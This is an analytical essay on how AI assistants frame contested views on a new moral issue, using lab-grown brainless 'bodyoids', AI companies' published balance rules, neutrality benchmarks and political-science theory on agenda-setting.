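# Presenting several views on a new moral issue before any sides exist

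## Issues on which nobody has taken sides yet

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude moral questions. When a question is contested, the companies that build these assistants usually want them to describe the main positions fairly and let the user decide. But on a new question, people may not have taken any positions yet, or may have made only a few scattered remarks. The assistant then has to work out for itself what the positions are.

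The debate over euthanasia is unresolved, but its sides are well known, which helps an assistant summarise it. The Netherlands and Belgium legalised euthanasia in 2002, and both laws list the conditions under which a doctor may end a patient's life. Gallup has polled Americans on the subject since 1947. In Britain, where the argument is mostly about letting doctors supply lethal drugs to dying patients, Dignity in Dying campaigns for a change in the law and Care Not Killing campaigns against one. The two sides have also long disagreed about terms, with British supporters mostly saying "assisted dying" and opponents "assisted suicide". An assistant can still summarise the debate badly, for instance by leaving out the disability-rights objectors, but a reader can catch the omission because those objectors have published their views.

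A *position* is an answer to the issue that someone could hold, whether or not anyone does. On euthanasia, one position is that any healthy adult may have a lethal prescription on request, and another is that the law should forbid even the withdrawal of a feeding tube. A *side* is a position that someone writing a response about the issue treats as one they must include. Many summaries of the euthanasia debate include neither of these two positions, so in those summaries neither is a side.

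An *axis* is a question used to sort people or positions. The usual axis for euthanasia is whether the law should allow it, though asking whether the doctor or the patient should decide would sort the same people differently. A *camp* is a group of people who identify with a position and with one another. A *consideration* is a reason that bears on the issue, and people who hold opposite positions can share it. For example, the fear that relatives will press an old person to die leads some people to oppose euthanasia and others to support it with a waiting period and a second doctor.

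An *emerging issue* is a moral question new enough that no parties, movements or settled bodies of opinion have formed around it. It can still have many positions and considerations, because a position can exist without anyone holding it. But it has no camps, so which positions count as sides depends almost entirely on the answer that presents them.

### The bodyoid proposal

Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, all at Stanford, raised an issue of this kind in *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, an opinion piece published in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 March 2025. They discussed using stem cells to grow whole human and animal bodies that could never be conscious or perceive anything, and called these bodies "bodyoids". Researchers could experiment on bodyoids without any risk of causing pain, and surgeons could transplant their organs. People could also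 eat meat from animal bodyoids without killing any creature that feels.

The three authors conceded that nobody can make a bodyoid today, but they argued that stem-cell science, gene editing and artificial uteri together open a path to one. They called the ethical concerns substantial, above all for human bodyoids. They left open the central question of whether these bodies would count as human beings who deserve the same respect as the rest of us, and if so, why.

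Several older disputes partly resemble this one, including the dispute over brain death. In 1974 the physician and bioethicist Willard Gaylin published an essay in *Harper's* called "Harvesting the Dead", about patients whose brains had died and whom doctors had recently learned to keep on life support for long periods so that surgeons could remove their organs. *Welcome to the Bioemporium* (Elliott, 2026) returns to such bodies and to their promise for research and medical education. Unlike a bodyoid, a brain-dead body was once a person, who may have agreed to this or refused it and who usually has a family. Many of the main arguments about brain death concern consent, but a bodyoid involves nobody whose consent could be sought, except perhaps the donor of the cells.

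Some people already have an answer from the dispute over abortion and embryo research. Catholic World Report's *The use of human “bodyoids”* (2025) argues that a bodyoid is a person because it is a living human body, and every living human body is a person. Other familiar arguments about embryos transfer poorly, though. One appeals to the mind an embryo will develop if all goes well, but a bodyoid is designed not to develop one, so the argument works only in the odd form that its makers took that future away. On the opposing side, the argument from a woman's control over her own body does not apply if the bodyoid is grown in an artificial uterus, because nobody is pregnant.

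*Ετοιμάζουν ανθρώπινους κλώνους χωρίς εγκέφαλο να χρησιμοποιούνται για όργανα αντί για πειραματόζωα*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbomb, reports that Julia Baines, head of science policy at the British branch of the animal-rights organisation PETA, called the use of human DNA for testing clearly superior to experiments on animals. She attached strict ethical conditions to prevent the creation of new beings capable of pain or consciousness. If the report is accurate, PETA sides here with biotechnology investors against religious conservatives, an alignment one would hardly expect from the debate over animal testing.

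### How far sides have formed since

By early October 2026, Aaron Kheriaty of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, had already written against bodyoids in The Free Press' *Scientists Want to Make Real-Life Zombies* (2025). Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* (2026) had introduced the public to a company called R3 Bio. The "organ sacks" are monkey structures with all the typical organs except a brain, as Futurism's *Meat Space* explains. A week later, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the founders had a larger aim, to make brainless clones of the human body.

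R3 Bio rejects that report. Silicon Canals quotes the company as calling any allegation that it intends to create human clones "categorically false". Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) reproduces a statement that the company works with microscopic structures in cell culture. Whether or not the reports are true, they shifted the question from what scientists might do one day to what investors may already be funding.

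People object to bodyoids for different reasons. Catholic World Report's case rests on what the body is, while much of the case in *Brainless humans?*, published by the conservative American outlet Blaze Media, rests on who would own and sell it. Someone could accept the complaint about companies and still reject the claim that a body with no brain is a person. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026) connects the two objections, arguing that once a class of human beings becomes economically useful, the theories that exclude them from moral concern grow more elaborate and better funded. These writers may end up in one camp, but for now they have published separately, and no party programme, statute or campaign group devoted to bodyoids seems to have appeared.

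The absence of sides is a matter of degree, and opinion polls show this better than the commentary does. In November 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern put three questions to 300 American adults for *Anencephaly Infant Organ Donation Survey*. Anencephaly is a condition in which a baby is born without much of the brain or skull and usually dies within days. One question was whether it should be allowed to engineer embryos to have the condition specifically for organ donation, and 19% said yes, 67% said no, and 14% were unsure or gave no answer.

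That survey seems to be about the closest anyone has come to a poll on human bodyoids, and two thirds of its respondents leaned one way. The evidence is thin, because the survey did not use the word "bodyoid", respondents spent an average of 55 seconds on all of it, and Gwern doubts how well they understood the questions and suspects that different wording would have produced different numbers. The respondents who leaned the same way are also not a camp, since they may not know of one another or care about the issue the next day.

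A more instructive question, earlier in the same survey, asked whether surgeons could ethically take organs from babies born with the condition, with the parents' consent, in a way that ends the baby's life, to save another child. 40% said yes and only 7% said no, because Gwern had also offered the answer "only after natural death" and 48% took it. If the survey had offered only yes or no, that 48% would have had to choose one, and the public would have looked either much more hostile to the practice or much more favourable. The fall from 40% to 19% between the two questions also suggests that some people who could accept using a body that nature had produced are troubled by making one on purpose.

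Party and religion can begin to divide people even earlier than this. Human brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that scientists grow in the laboratory. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HBO Topline Report* (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to them were split about evenly between positive, negative, and neutral or undecided, although 58.7% at least somewhat supported the research. Preferences were more distinct when the researchers broke the answers down by party, religion and education. These differences suggest where sides might form, even though a large share of the public felt neutral or apathetic about the technology.

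Opinion on bodyoids may also change for reasons other than argument. Greely told Wired that he expects a strong "yuck factor", but that it will depend partly on how bodyoids look and behave, which nobody yet knows. The clearest version of the example is therefore the issue as it stood in the spring of 2025, when the opinion piece had just come out and nobody had written a reply.

### One hundred invented people

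This example uses 100 invented people who read the piece that spring. The numbers below are also invented, and no survey supports them. Each person has thought about human bodyoids long enough to say whether we owe such a body protection and whether companies should be allowed to produce it for profit.

| | Companies may not produce it for profit | Companies may produce it for profit |
|---|---|---|
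| **We owe it protection** | 30 | 15 |
| **We do not owe it protection** | 35 | 20 |

"Protection" means limits on what anyone may do to the body, for the body's own sake. It can be much weaker than a right to life, so the 15 people who want protection but would still allow companies to be involved aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Someone may think that a bodyoid deserves respectful handling, much as a corpse does, and see no more wrong in a licensed company growing one than in a private firm running a hospice.

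The 30 who want protection and no profit include both people who agree with Catholic World Report that the body is a person and people who would let a public hospital grow bodyoids under strict rules. The 35 think there is no person in a bodyoid to protect, but they dislike the idea of a market in human bodies. The remaining 20 see bodyoids as a welcome medical product.

People in different groups often share concerns. Many of the 30, who fear for the body, worry that a firm with orders to fill might grow careless about checking that the brain is really absent. Many of the 35 worry about this too, because they are sure that a true bodyoid feels nothing but less sure that a company would always produce a true one.

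None of the four groups is an organized side. The 35 people in the largest group have never met, have no name for their view, and would probably be surprised to learn that it is the most common one.

### What the assistant has to choose

Suppose one of the 100 now asks an AI assistant for "the different views" on bodyoids. The assistant has to choose which disagreement to organize its answer around, and more than one choice could produce an accurate answer. It might write that some people regard a bodyoid as a human being who deserves respect, while others hold that without a brain there is nobody to respect. That answer groups the 35 with the 20. Or it might write that some people want companies to develop the technology and others want to keep it out of the market, which groups the 35 with the 30.

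The assistant also has to choose which positions to list. It could present two, the four in the table, or a longer set that includes a ban on all such research, permission for animal bodyoids only, and a delay until someone can show that the bodies feel nothing. People can still hold a position that the assistant leaves out, but this reader won't see it as one of the sides.

A new issue also needs names, both for the thing itself and for the people who disagree about it. "Bodyoid", "spare body", "organ sack" and "brainless clone" are all used for roughly the same idea, and few readers would feel the same about all four.

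An assistant also makes these choices when it answers a question about euthanasia, but legislators, campaigners and pollsters made most of them long ago, so a critic can compare the assistant's choices with theirs. In the spring of 2025, a critic of an answer about bodyoids had almost nothing to compare it with.

A strong thesis about this situation is that an assistant cannot choose the axis for comparing views, the list of views and their names without favoring some of the positions people could hold, and that its choices can affect which camps form.

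The claim about neutrality and the claim about creating camps could each be true without the other. A slanted description creates no camp if everyone soon forgets it, while a fair one might still give 35 strangers a name for what they have in common. The claim about neutrality also depends on what "neutral" means, since an assistant can favour somebody without intending to.

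## What an assistant has to go on when there are no recorded positions

AI companies publish rules for how their assistants should answer contested questions, and researchers have developed ways to score the answers. Both work best on disputes such as abortion or taxes, where laws, polls and published arguments show what people think. An assistant asked about bodyoids in the spring of 2025 would have had almost none of that to consult.

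### OpenAI's rule about significant views

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it directs the model to give relevant context, including laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives, and generally to take no stance. Where a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe "significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources". It should also give the strongest arguments for each position, and give each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

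That wording comes from the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates. OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a default in the new text. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

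On euthanasia, an assistant can follow the October 2025 instruction fairly mechanically, because a view backed by a statute and a campaign group is obviously significant. On bodyoids, when the opinion piece by Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi had just come out, "significant" could have meant several things. If it meant widely held, nobody had counted how many people held each view. If it meant published somewhere reliable, the opinion piece qualified and almost nothing else did, so an assistant following the instruction literally would have given most of its answer to three people who think the idea promising. They raised ethical concerns about their own proposal, but a reader would have met those concerns only in the proposers' words. If it meant well argued, the assistant would have had to judge the arguments itself, on a question where OpenAI wants it to take no stance.

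The instruction to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance has a similar problem. Among the 100 invented people, the largest share, 35%, would go to those who don't think a bodyoid is a person but dislike a market in human bodies, and no assistant could know that figure. Equal shares would depend on which views the assistant lists. If it lists all four groups, the 15 people who want protection but would allow profit get a quarter of the answer, while if it lists two views about profit, the 35 people who would allow it get half.

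Evidence can help show whether scientists could make a human body meant to feel nothing and whether it would feel anything, but it is much less help in deciding whether such a body deserves respect. An assistant that gives more space to claims backed by evidence may therefore write mostly about feasibility and pain, which favors people who already think feeling is what matters.

OpenAI also makes exceptions to balance. The model should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong, and it should give a straight answer where there is no moral ambiguity. Growing a human bodyoid for its organs might be such a violation if the bodyoid is a person, but might be closer to growing skin in a laboratory if it is not. The assistant can't know for certain which instruction applies without knowing whether a bodyoid is a person, and people are likely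 to disagree about that. In practice it would almost certainly treat the matter as contested, which seems sensible, but it would be predicting the disagreement before it had happened.

The October 2026 revision relies more on the model's own judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The new text also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, about a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" and so substitutes its own judgment for people's. An assistant that merely lists positions on bodyoids does not decide anything for future society, but it comes closer to doing so if it lists only the positions it expects to survive the debate.

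### Anthropic's default of balance

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, says that Claude should offer balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default. A business that builds a product on Claude can turn this default off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. Anthropic relies less on published sources than OpenAI does. Anthropic wants balance mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It also wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms that the people who hold it would recognise and endorse.

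For an old dispute, this standard is demanding, and outsiders can check whether Claude meets it. A Catholic bishop can say whether Claude has described the Church's view of embryos correctly. The 35 people in the largest invented group could do the same for their view if asked, but they have published nothing, so Claude would have no text to check its description against. It would have to imagine people who hold the view and guess whether they would accept the wording.

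Calling an issue "controversial" also presupposes some history of disagreement. Claude could easily predict that reasonable people would disagree about bodyoids, but it would be much harder to predict which points they would disagree on. Claude would need to know those points to give a balanced answer.

When there are few sources, OpenAI's instruction risks giving too much weight to whoever published first, while Anthropic's relies more on the model to come up with views itself. An encyclopedia editor working under a rule like OpenAI's can wait until others have written about a subject, but an assistant has to reply when someone asks. OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial.

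### Counting the views that an answer represents

Researchers have tried to measure balance in models' answers by asking people about them. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measures how fully an answer covers the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. It draws on 1,208 participants in the United States, 60 questions and eight models.

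The views come from the participants, who wrote their own answers to a question and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' answers. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike into clusters, each of which stands for one view. Participants also rated how well each model's answer represented what they thought, and an answer covers a cluster if that cluster's members rate it highly enough on average. The answer's score is the share of clusters it covers.

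The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. On average, then, an answer failed to represent more than half of the clusters.

This approach could work on an emerging issue because it needs people rather than published positions. Researchers could give the bodyoid article to 100 strangers and ask what they think. But the clusters would depend on which statements people voted on. If most of the statements were about whether the body is a person, people who agreed about that would be grouped together even if they disagreed about companies.

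The invented population shows how much this can matter. Suppose an assistant's answer gives the views of two of the four groups: the 30 who want protection and no profit, and the 35 who see nothing to protect but also want no profit. Suppose also that a cluster counts as represented when the answer gives the views of most of its members, a simpler rule than OvertonBench's.

| Clustering | Cluster | Members the answer speaks for | Represented? |
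|---|---|---|---|
| By protection | We owe it protection (45 people) | 30, or 67% | Yes |
| By protection | We do not owe it protection (55 people) | 35, or 64% | Yes |
| By profit | Companies may not produce it for profit (65 people) | 65, or 100% | Yes |
| By profit | Companies may produce it for profit (35 people) | 0 | No |

The same answer scores 1.0 when people are clustered by protection and 0.5 when the same people are clustered by profit. It leaves out 35 people either way. In the first clustering, those 35 are split between two clusters in which most members find their view in the answer, so leaving them out does not lower the score. Using all four groups as clusters would also give 0.5.

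The 35 people who would allow profit have no organisation to complain on their behalf, so a researcher who clustered by protection might never learn that the answer left them out.

### Equal approval from both sides

A second measure is whether people on opposing sides approve of an answer. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposed that a neutral answer is one with *maximum equal approval*, meaning that as many people as possible on each side would call it fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side.

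Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formula and tested it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer gets from each of two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other possible answer would get more approval from one group without losing approval from the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the answer on that frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

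y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y on the Pareto frontier

Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A gets 0.90 from the first group and 0.30 from the second, answer B gets 0.70 and 0.65, and answer C gets 0.50 from both. C has no gap, but both groups prefer B, so C is not on the frontier. Of A and B, B has the smaller gap, so it is the neutral answer. Without the frontier, an answer that everyone disliked equally could count as neutral.

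Nobody can compute the formula until the sides are defined. For each of 20 issues, Stray and colleagues searched the internet and the Roper Center's archive of American opinion polls for what they call the "canonical question", a commonly asked survey question that captures the main disagreement. For abortion it was "Should abortion be legal?", and the two sides were people who said legal in all or most cases and people who said illegal in all or most cases. Because each issue has its own question, the method does not force every issue onto a single scale from liberal to conservative.

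The researchers then took ten Reddit posts per issue, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and generated eight answers to each post. Five were the ordinary answers of five models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three as instructed. Two were written from the perspective of one side each, and the third was a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it.

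Every issue had at least one answer that both sides rated highly. The balanced answer reached maximum equal approval most often, and the two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5% on average. Its approval was also less than 10% below that of an answer written from the participant's own side. This suggests that people who disagree strongly about abortion or gun control can still agree on what a fair answer is. The models' ordinary answers did less well. On average, the liberal side approved more of the answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, while the side that favored Grok's answers varied by issue.

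The archives contain no canonical question about bodyoids. Gwern's survey comes closest, but the 48% who answered "only after natural death" could count as a third side. The formula can handle more than two groups, but it cannot determine how many there are.

A researcher could write a new question and ask people their positions directly, as the study did for abortion, but the result would depend on the question. If people approved only of answers that described their own view, the invented answer that speaks for the 30 and the 35 would have the approval of 67% of one side and 64% of the other when people are grouped by protection, a gap of three points. When they are grouped by profit, everyone on one side would approve and nobody on the other would. Real people are more generous, since participants in the study often approved of answers that gave equal space to their opponents, but the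 gap would still be larger when they are grouped by profit.

Stray and colleagues say that deciding how to measure an issue's sides takes care. Even then, people could dispute who counts as a side. This is a limited worry for the study's 20 issues, because pollsters have asked similar questions for years and readers can compare the study with those polls. Without past polls to compare, a dispute over an emerging issue would be about nearly everything the score depends on.

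Approval may also be weaker evidence that an answer is balanced when readers have only just heard of an issue, because they may not yet know which positions are missing. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years will notice if an answer leaves out their position. But one of the 35 who object only to the market might read that some people think a bodyoid is a person and others do not, find this fair, and never notice that their own objection is missing.

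### What a model uses instead

If the rules and measures leave the positions open, the most obvious place for a model to find them is in older disputes. Its training data includes a great deal about abortion, cloning, brain death and the sale of organs, and each of these disputes has established sides that a model can reuse. An answer based on the abortion debate will be about whether the body is a person, while one based on organ sales will be about money. Neither is a bad place to start, and people who think about new moral questions do much the same. But an answer seldom mentions which old dispute supplied its sides, so a reader may take them for the sides of the new one.

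A model has also learned the form of a pro-and-con answer. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's example of a good answer on taxing the wealthy has a paragraph on benefits, a paragraph on drawbacks and a last sentence about weighing them. The examples on affirmative action and adopting a dog also have two sides, but all three are familiar questions whose sides are easy to find. The examples added in October 2026 may not help much either. Mowshowitz complains that many of them have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

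The balanced answer in the study by Stray and colleagues succeeded, but this shows only that two short paragraphs can satisfy both sides once researchers have established that there are two. On bodyoids, the same form could also lead a model to report something false. "Proponents argue" and "critics argue" imply that such people exist, and when the opinion piece had just appeared, no critic had replied to it. A model could avoid this by writing that someone might object, though it would sound less informed.

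The user's wording is another source. Asking whether companies should be allowed to grow spare human bodies makes the question about companies, while asking whether it is wrong to create a human being without a brain makes it about the body and also calls that body a human being. OpenAI tries to prevent a related problem, in which the model infers what the user wants to hear. According to Infobae, users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have described themselves as committed Democrats, who should still get both camps' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view.

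That protection works well when there are two camps to present. But on bodyoids, a model could ignore everything it knows about the user's politics and still let the user's wording define what the disagreement is about. Stray and colleagues found significantly lower approval for answers to politically charged prompts than for answers to neutral prompts on the same issue. This does not show that the models adopted the users' framing, because charged questions may be harder to answer well.

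Finally, many assistants can search the web. Which pages come up first matters more when only a few discuss an issue than when hundreds do. In the spring of 2025, a search on bodyoids could have returned the opinion piece and perhaps some reports of it. A search in October 2026 could also have returned Catholic World Report's argument that a bodyoid is a person, Blaze Media's worries about who would own it, and Wired's article about "organ sacks". The same question might therefore have produced different sets of sides in 2025 and 2026, mainly because a few writers had taken an interest. With so few pages, a single new one could add a side, whether it was a philosopher's essay or a company's press release.

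### How wide a range models produce

All of this would matter less if models reliably produced a wide range of views on their own, but the available evidence suggests that their ordinary answers are less varied than the views of their readers. Besides the OvertonBench scores, this evidence includes a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, conducted as part of the research behind Community Alignment, a large dataset of people's choices between alternative AI answers. The survey found that people's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 models did. Stray and colleagues cite this work as evidence that default answers under-represent the range of possible ones, which was part of their reason for generating additional kinds of answer. They also note that the dataset has no political prompts, so it bears only indirectly on moral controversies.

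Asking a model for more views probably helps. Adding a perspective can never lower an answer's score on OvertonBench, but Stray and colleagues object that adding one group's view can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. The additional views also may not be very different from each other. PERSPECTRA, a benchmark that combines arguments from the debating site Kialo with the looser language of Reddit, includes a task in which models count the distinct opinions in a set of arguments. The models tended to count too many, which suggests that they can mistake a rewording for a new opinion. A model with that weakness could offer eight positions on bodyoids, five of them roughly the same, and a user who had never seen the issue before would have trouble noticing.

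PERSPECTRA tests whether models can tell supplied opinions apart, which is a different skill from thinking of them. It also takes its arguments from existing debates, and the approval study took its 20 issues from topics on which American opinion is most divided. Neither shows how well a model does on an issue without recorded positions. A model could do worse on such an issue because it has less to copy, or better in some respects because it has no standard pair of sides to fall back on.

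Bodyoids would make a reasonable test case. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before March 2025, give it only the opinion piece, and ask it to list possible positions. They could then check whether the list included the religious case for personhood, the objection to private ownership, and the conditional support that Newsbomb attributes to a PETA scientist. This would test only whether the list covered the views of people who later published. To find out whether it also covered the views of people like the 35, the researchers would have to ask people who had written nothing.

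## Choosing the question that divides people

An answer about bodyoids has to say what people disagree about, and that choice sorts people into sides before the reader has seen any arguments. The 100 invented people split 45 to 55 when the question is about protection and 35 to 65 when it is about profit, even though their views are the same in both cases.

The 35 who object only to the market side with the 20 on the first question and with the 30 on the second, while the 15 side with the 30 first and then the 20. Of the 4,950 possible pairs among the 100 people, 2,500 are allies on one question and opponents on the other.

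The result changes again if the assistant asks a third question, whether bodyoids call for any special limit on how people treat them or on who may sell them. Everyone except the 20 wants at least one such limit.

| Question | Yes | No | Who sides with the 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do we owe the body protection? | 45 | 55 | The 20 |
| May companies produce it for profit? | 35 | 65 | The 30 |
| Should there be any special limit? | 80 | 20 | The 30 and the 15 |

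The 20 are in the majority only on the first question, so a company that wanted its supporters to look mainstream would do well to talk about protection. The 20 would then belong to a majority of 55, even though 35 of those 55 want no companies involved.

### Schattschneider's competing conflicts

In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of a book on American democracy, Schattschneider (1960) drew the electorate as a circle and ran different lines across it. Each line divides the same people differently, which gives them different allies, produces a different majority and changes what the conflict is about. He concluded that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

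Schattschneider's argument depends on the idea that a conflict unites people as well as dividing them. To fight on the same side, people have to put aside their other disagreements. The 30 and the 35 could campaign together against bodyoid companies, but they would have to stop arguing about whether the body itself matters. He thought conflicts compete for this reason. People can't keep an old alliance while building an incompatible new one, so a new conflict becomes dominant only if the old one fades or somebody pushes it aside. One of his examples is the Populist movement of American farmers in the 1890s. Its opponents split the western branch from the southern one by reviving the hostility between the regions.

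The chapter illustrates this theory with historical examples but does not test it. Schattschneider also thought that most attempts to start a conflict fail, because an issue exists only once people on both sides have joined the fight. By that standard, an assistant that sorts readers by their opinions on protection has not started a conflict over it.

But an assistant also meets less resistance than a politician would. In an established conflict, the majority has a reason to defend the dividing line that made it a majority. When the bodyoid article had just appeared, there was no such majority, so an assistant could draw the line almost anywhere without anyone objecting.

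### Riker and the Powell amendment

The political scientist William Riker coined the word *heresthetic* for the art of winning by changing the structure of a choice. Tulis, commenting on Riker's later work, quotes him distinguishing it from rhetoric, which is persuasion, whereas conviction is "at best secondary" in heresthetic. A losing politician can split the winning majority, without changing anyone's mind, by raising another question on which its members disagree.

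One example in Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) is a bill the House of Representatives considered in 1956 to spend $1.6 billion of federal money on school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment to deny the money to places that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated public schools. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment*, published that March, reported his argument that federal money would otherwise help Southern districts get around the ruling. It also predicted that the amendment would probably kill the bill, because Southern senators would block it.

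The bill never reached the Senate. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192. The same day, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*, members voted 262 to 158 against replacing the bill with the Eisenhower administration's own programme. The House then defeated the amended bill.

A simplified House with three equal blocs shows how this could happen even if a majority wanted to fund schools:

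| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants aid and desegregation | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Wants aid but not desegregation | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Opposes aid | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

The first two blocs prefer the original bill to no bill, so it would pass without the amendment. But the first and third prefer the amended bill to the original, so they adopt the amendment. The second and third prefer no bill to the amended one, so they then defeat it. Every option loses to another, which political scientists call a *cycle*.

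The same result is possible without a cycle. Suppose the third bloc likes the amended bill least. It can still vote for the amendment, knowing that the second bloc will then abandon the bill. This is *strategic voting*, in which people vote against their real preference at one stage to get a better final result. According to *Assuming irrational actors* (Mackie, 2003), Riker's first version of the story offered both explanations, and his second dropped the cycle and revised the account of strategic voting.

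Mackie's main objection is that the first bloc could have voted strategically too, by opposing an amendment it liked to save a bill it wanted. Riker answered that these members had to satisfy constituents whose preferences were irrational. But Mackie points out that when the same issues came up again in 1957, the members who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did vote strategically. This is strong evidence against Riker's explanation, since it is hard to see why constituents would have kept their representatives from voting strategically in one year and not in the next.

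It is also uncertain how much the amendment contributed to the defeat. Time called it the trigger, but also blamed conservative Republicans who opposed federal school aid in principle.

In *Public Choice Defended*, a review of Mackie's book, Levmore replies that refuting a theorist's examples does not refute the theory. He imagines voters choosing which country should receive foreign aid, with a majority for Egypt. An opponent could try to split this majority by proposing that Egypt must spend the money in the United States, and if that failed, by proposing a larger sum or some other condition. Levmore thinks almost any winning coalition will eventually divide if someone keeps adding alternatives. Mackie answers that such divisions may be about very little, though Levmore notes that small differences can matter a great deal to the people they affect.

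Levmore seems right about the mechanism, which is easy to reproduce with bodyoids. Of the 100 people, 65 would support a ban on producing them for profit. If someone added a clause saying that we owe the body protection, only the 30 would agree with both parts. The ban would lose its majority if enough of the 35 disliked the clause more than they disliked the market.

Mackie's evidence from 1957 also shows that people can recognise when a question would divide them from their allies and refuse to be divided. Those members of Congress had watched the bill fail the year before and knew who their allies were. Someone reading about bodyoids for the first time has no such experience and doesn't know who their allies are, so they have less reason to notice that a different question would have given them different allies.

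Powell wanted the amendment to stop federal money from supporting segregation, according to The Harvard Crimson. An added question can split a majority even when the person who adds it doesn't intend to, and that case is more relevant to an assistant. *An Intellectual Odyssey* quotes a later book by Riker in which politicians form "the set of considered issues" out of a "misty swamp" of things people talk about. With bodyoids, an assistant may choose which issues a reader considers before any politician has shown an interest.

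### The pull of left and right

The easiest question to choose is often one that people already use. Schattschneider observed that some issues come to dominate politics because they fit easily with a cluster of older divisions that split people along the same lines. Someone explaining a new issue has a similar reason to attach it to an old one, since readers already understand the old one.

Presenting a conservative view and a progressive one lets a reader who has never heard of bodyoids guess where they stand. The guess may be a good one, since party was one of the things that made people's preferences more distinct in the Wisconsin survey on brain organoids.

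Restrictive answers to the two questions about bodyoids suggest opposite political sides. In American politics, concern for human life without consciousness sounds conservative because of the abortion debate, while hostility to companies sounds progressive. Suppose an assistant scores people on a scale where high means "right" and low means "left". It adds one point for wanting protection and one for allowing profit, and subtracts a point for each opposite answer.

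| Group | Protection | Profit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15: protection, profit allowed | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| The 30: protection, no profit | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The 20: no protection, profit allowed | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The 35: no protection, no profit | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An answer with one view from each end of this scale would describe the 15 and the 35 and leave out the other half of the population. The 30 and the 20 would also look like moderates who agree with each other, though they disagree about both questions and may feel strongly about each. Some real positions also cross the usual line, such as the conservative outlet Blaze Media's worries about ownership.

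### One score or several

*How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) studies what happens when a system that shows people other views stops relying on a single scale. The study used 364 arguments from Debate.org about whether to allow animal hunting. One version of the system scored each argument from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The other recorded whether the argument was for, against or neutral on each of five concepts, including "hunter" and "outdoor activity".

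Each participant first wrote down their own view. The system then showed them five viewpoints, one at a time. It set a limit on how far a viewpoint could be from the participant's own, and within that limit it chose the unseen one that added most to what they had already seen. After each viewpoint, it asked five questions about what the speaker thought and why. Of the 63 people who finished, 31 used the version with the single score and 32 used the version with the five concepts. Both versions followed the same selection rule, so any difference between them came from how they represented the views.

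With the single score, the system soon presented a viewpoint at each score within the limit. After that, nothing else counted as new, and the system went back to viewpoints close to the participant's own. Just over half of the viewpoints in this version had the same score as the participant. The 31 sessions produced only 6 different sequences of distances from the participant's view, while the 32 sessions with five concepts produced 24.

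The five-concept version also covered more of the topic. Five concepts with three stances each make 15 combinations, and its sessions covered 13.7 of them on average, compared with 11.0 for the single score. This result is less impressive because the five-concept version chose viewpoints by how many new combinations they added, which is also how the researchers measured coverage.

Seeing a wider range of views did not clearly help people understand them. Each participant later tried to say where one of the speakers had stood on each concept. Participants got 48.7% right with five concepts and 43.9% with the single score, compared with about 33% for guessing. The 4.8-point difference could easily be chance, and the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The reasons people gave in their answers did not become deeper either. These results support using several questions to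 find disagreements that a single scale hides, but they give little reason to expect that readers will understand the disagreements better.

The participants' mistakes may matter more for a new issue. They did about as well on concepts where they disagreed with the speaker (51% right) as on those where they agreed (56%). Accuracy fell to 35% where either of them was neutral, and was 24% where only the participant was neutral. Tarvirdians and colleagues treat the 24% figure as exploratory, partly because many of the labels behind it changed when they measured them again. If it holds up, people have the most trouble following a view on questions where they have no view themselves, which could be most of the questions on an emerging issue.

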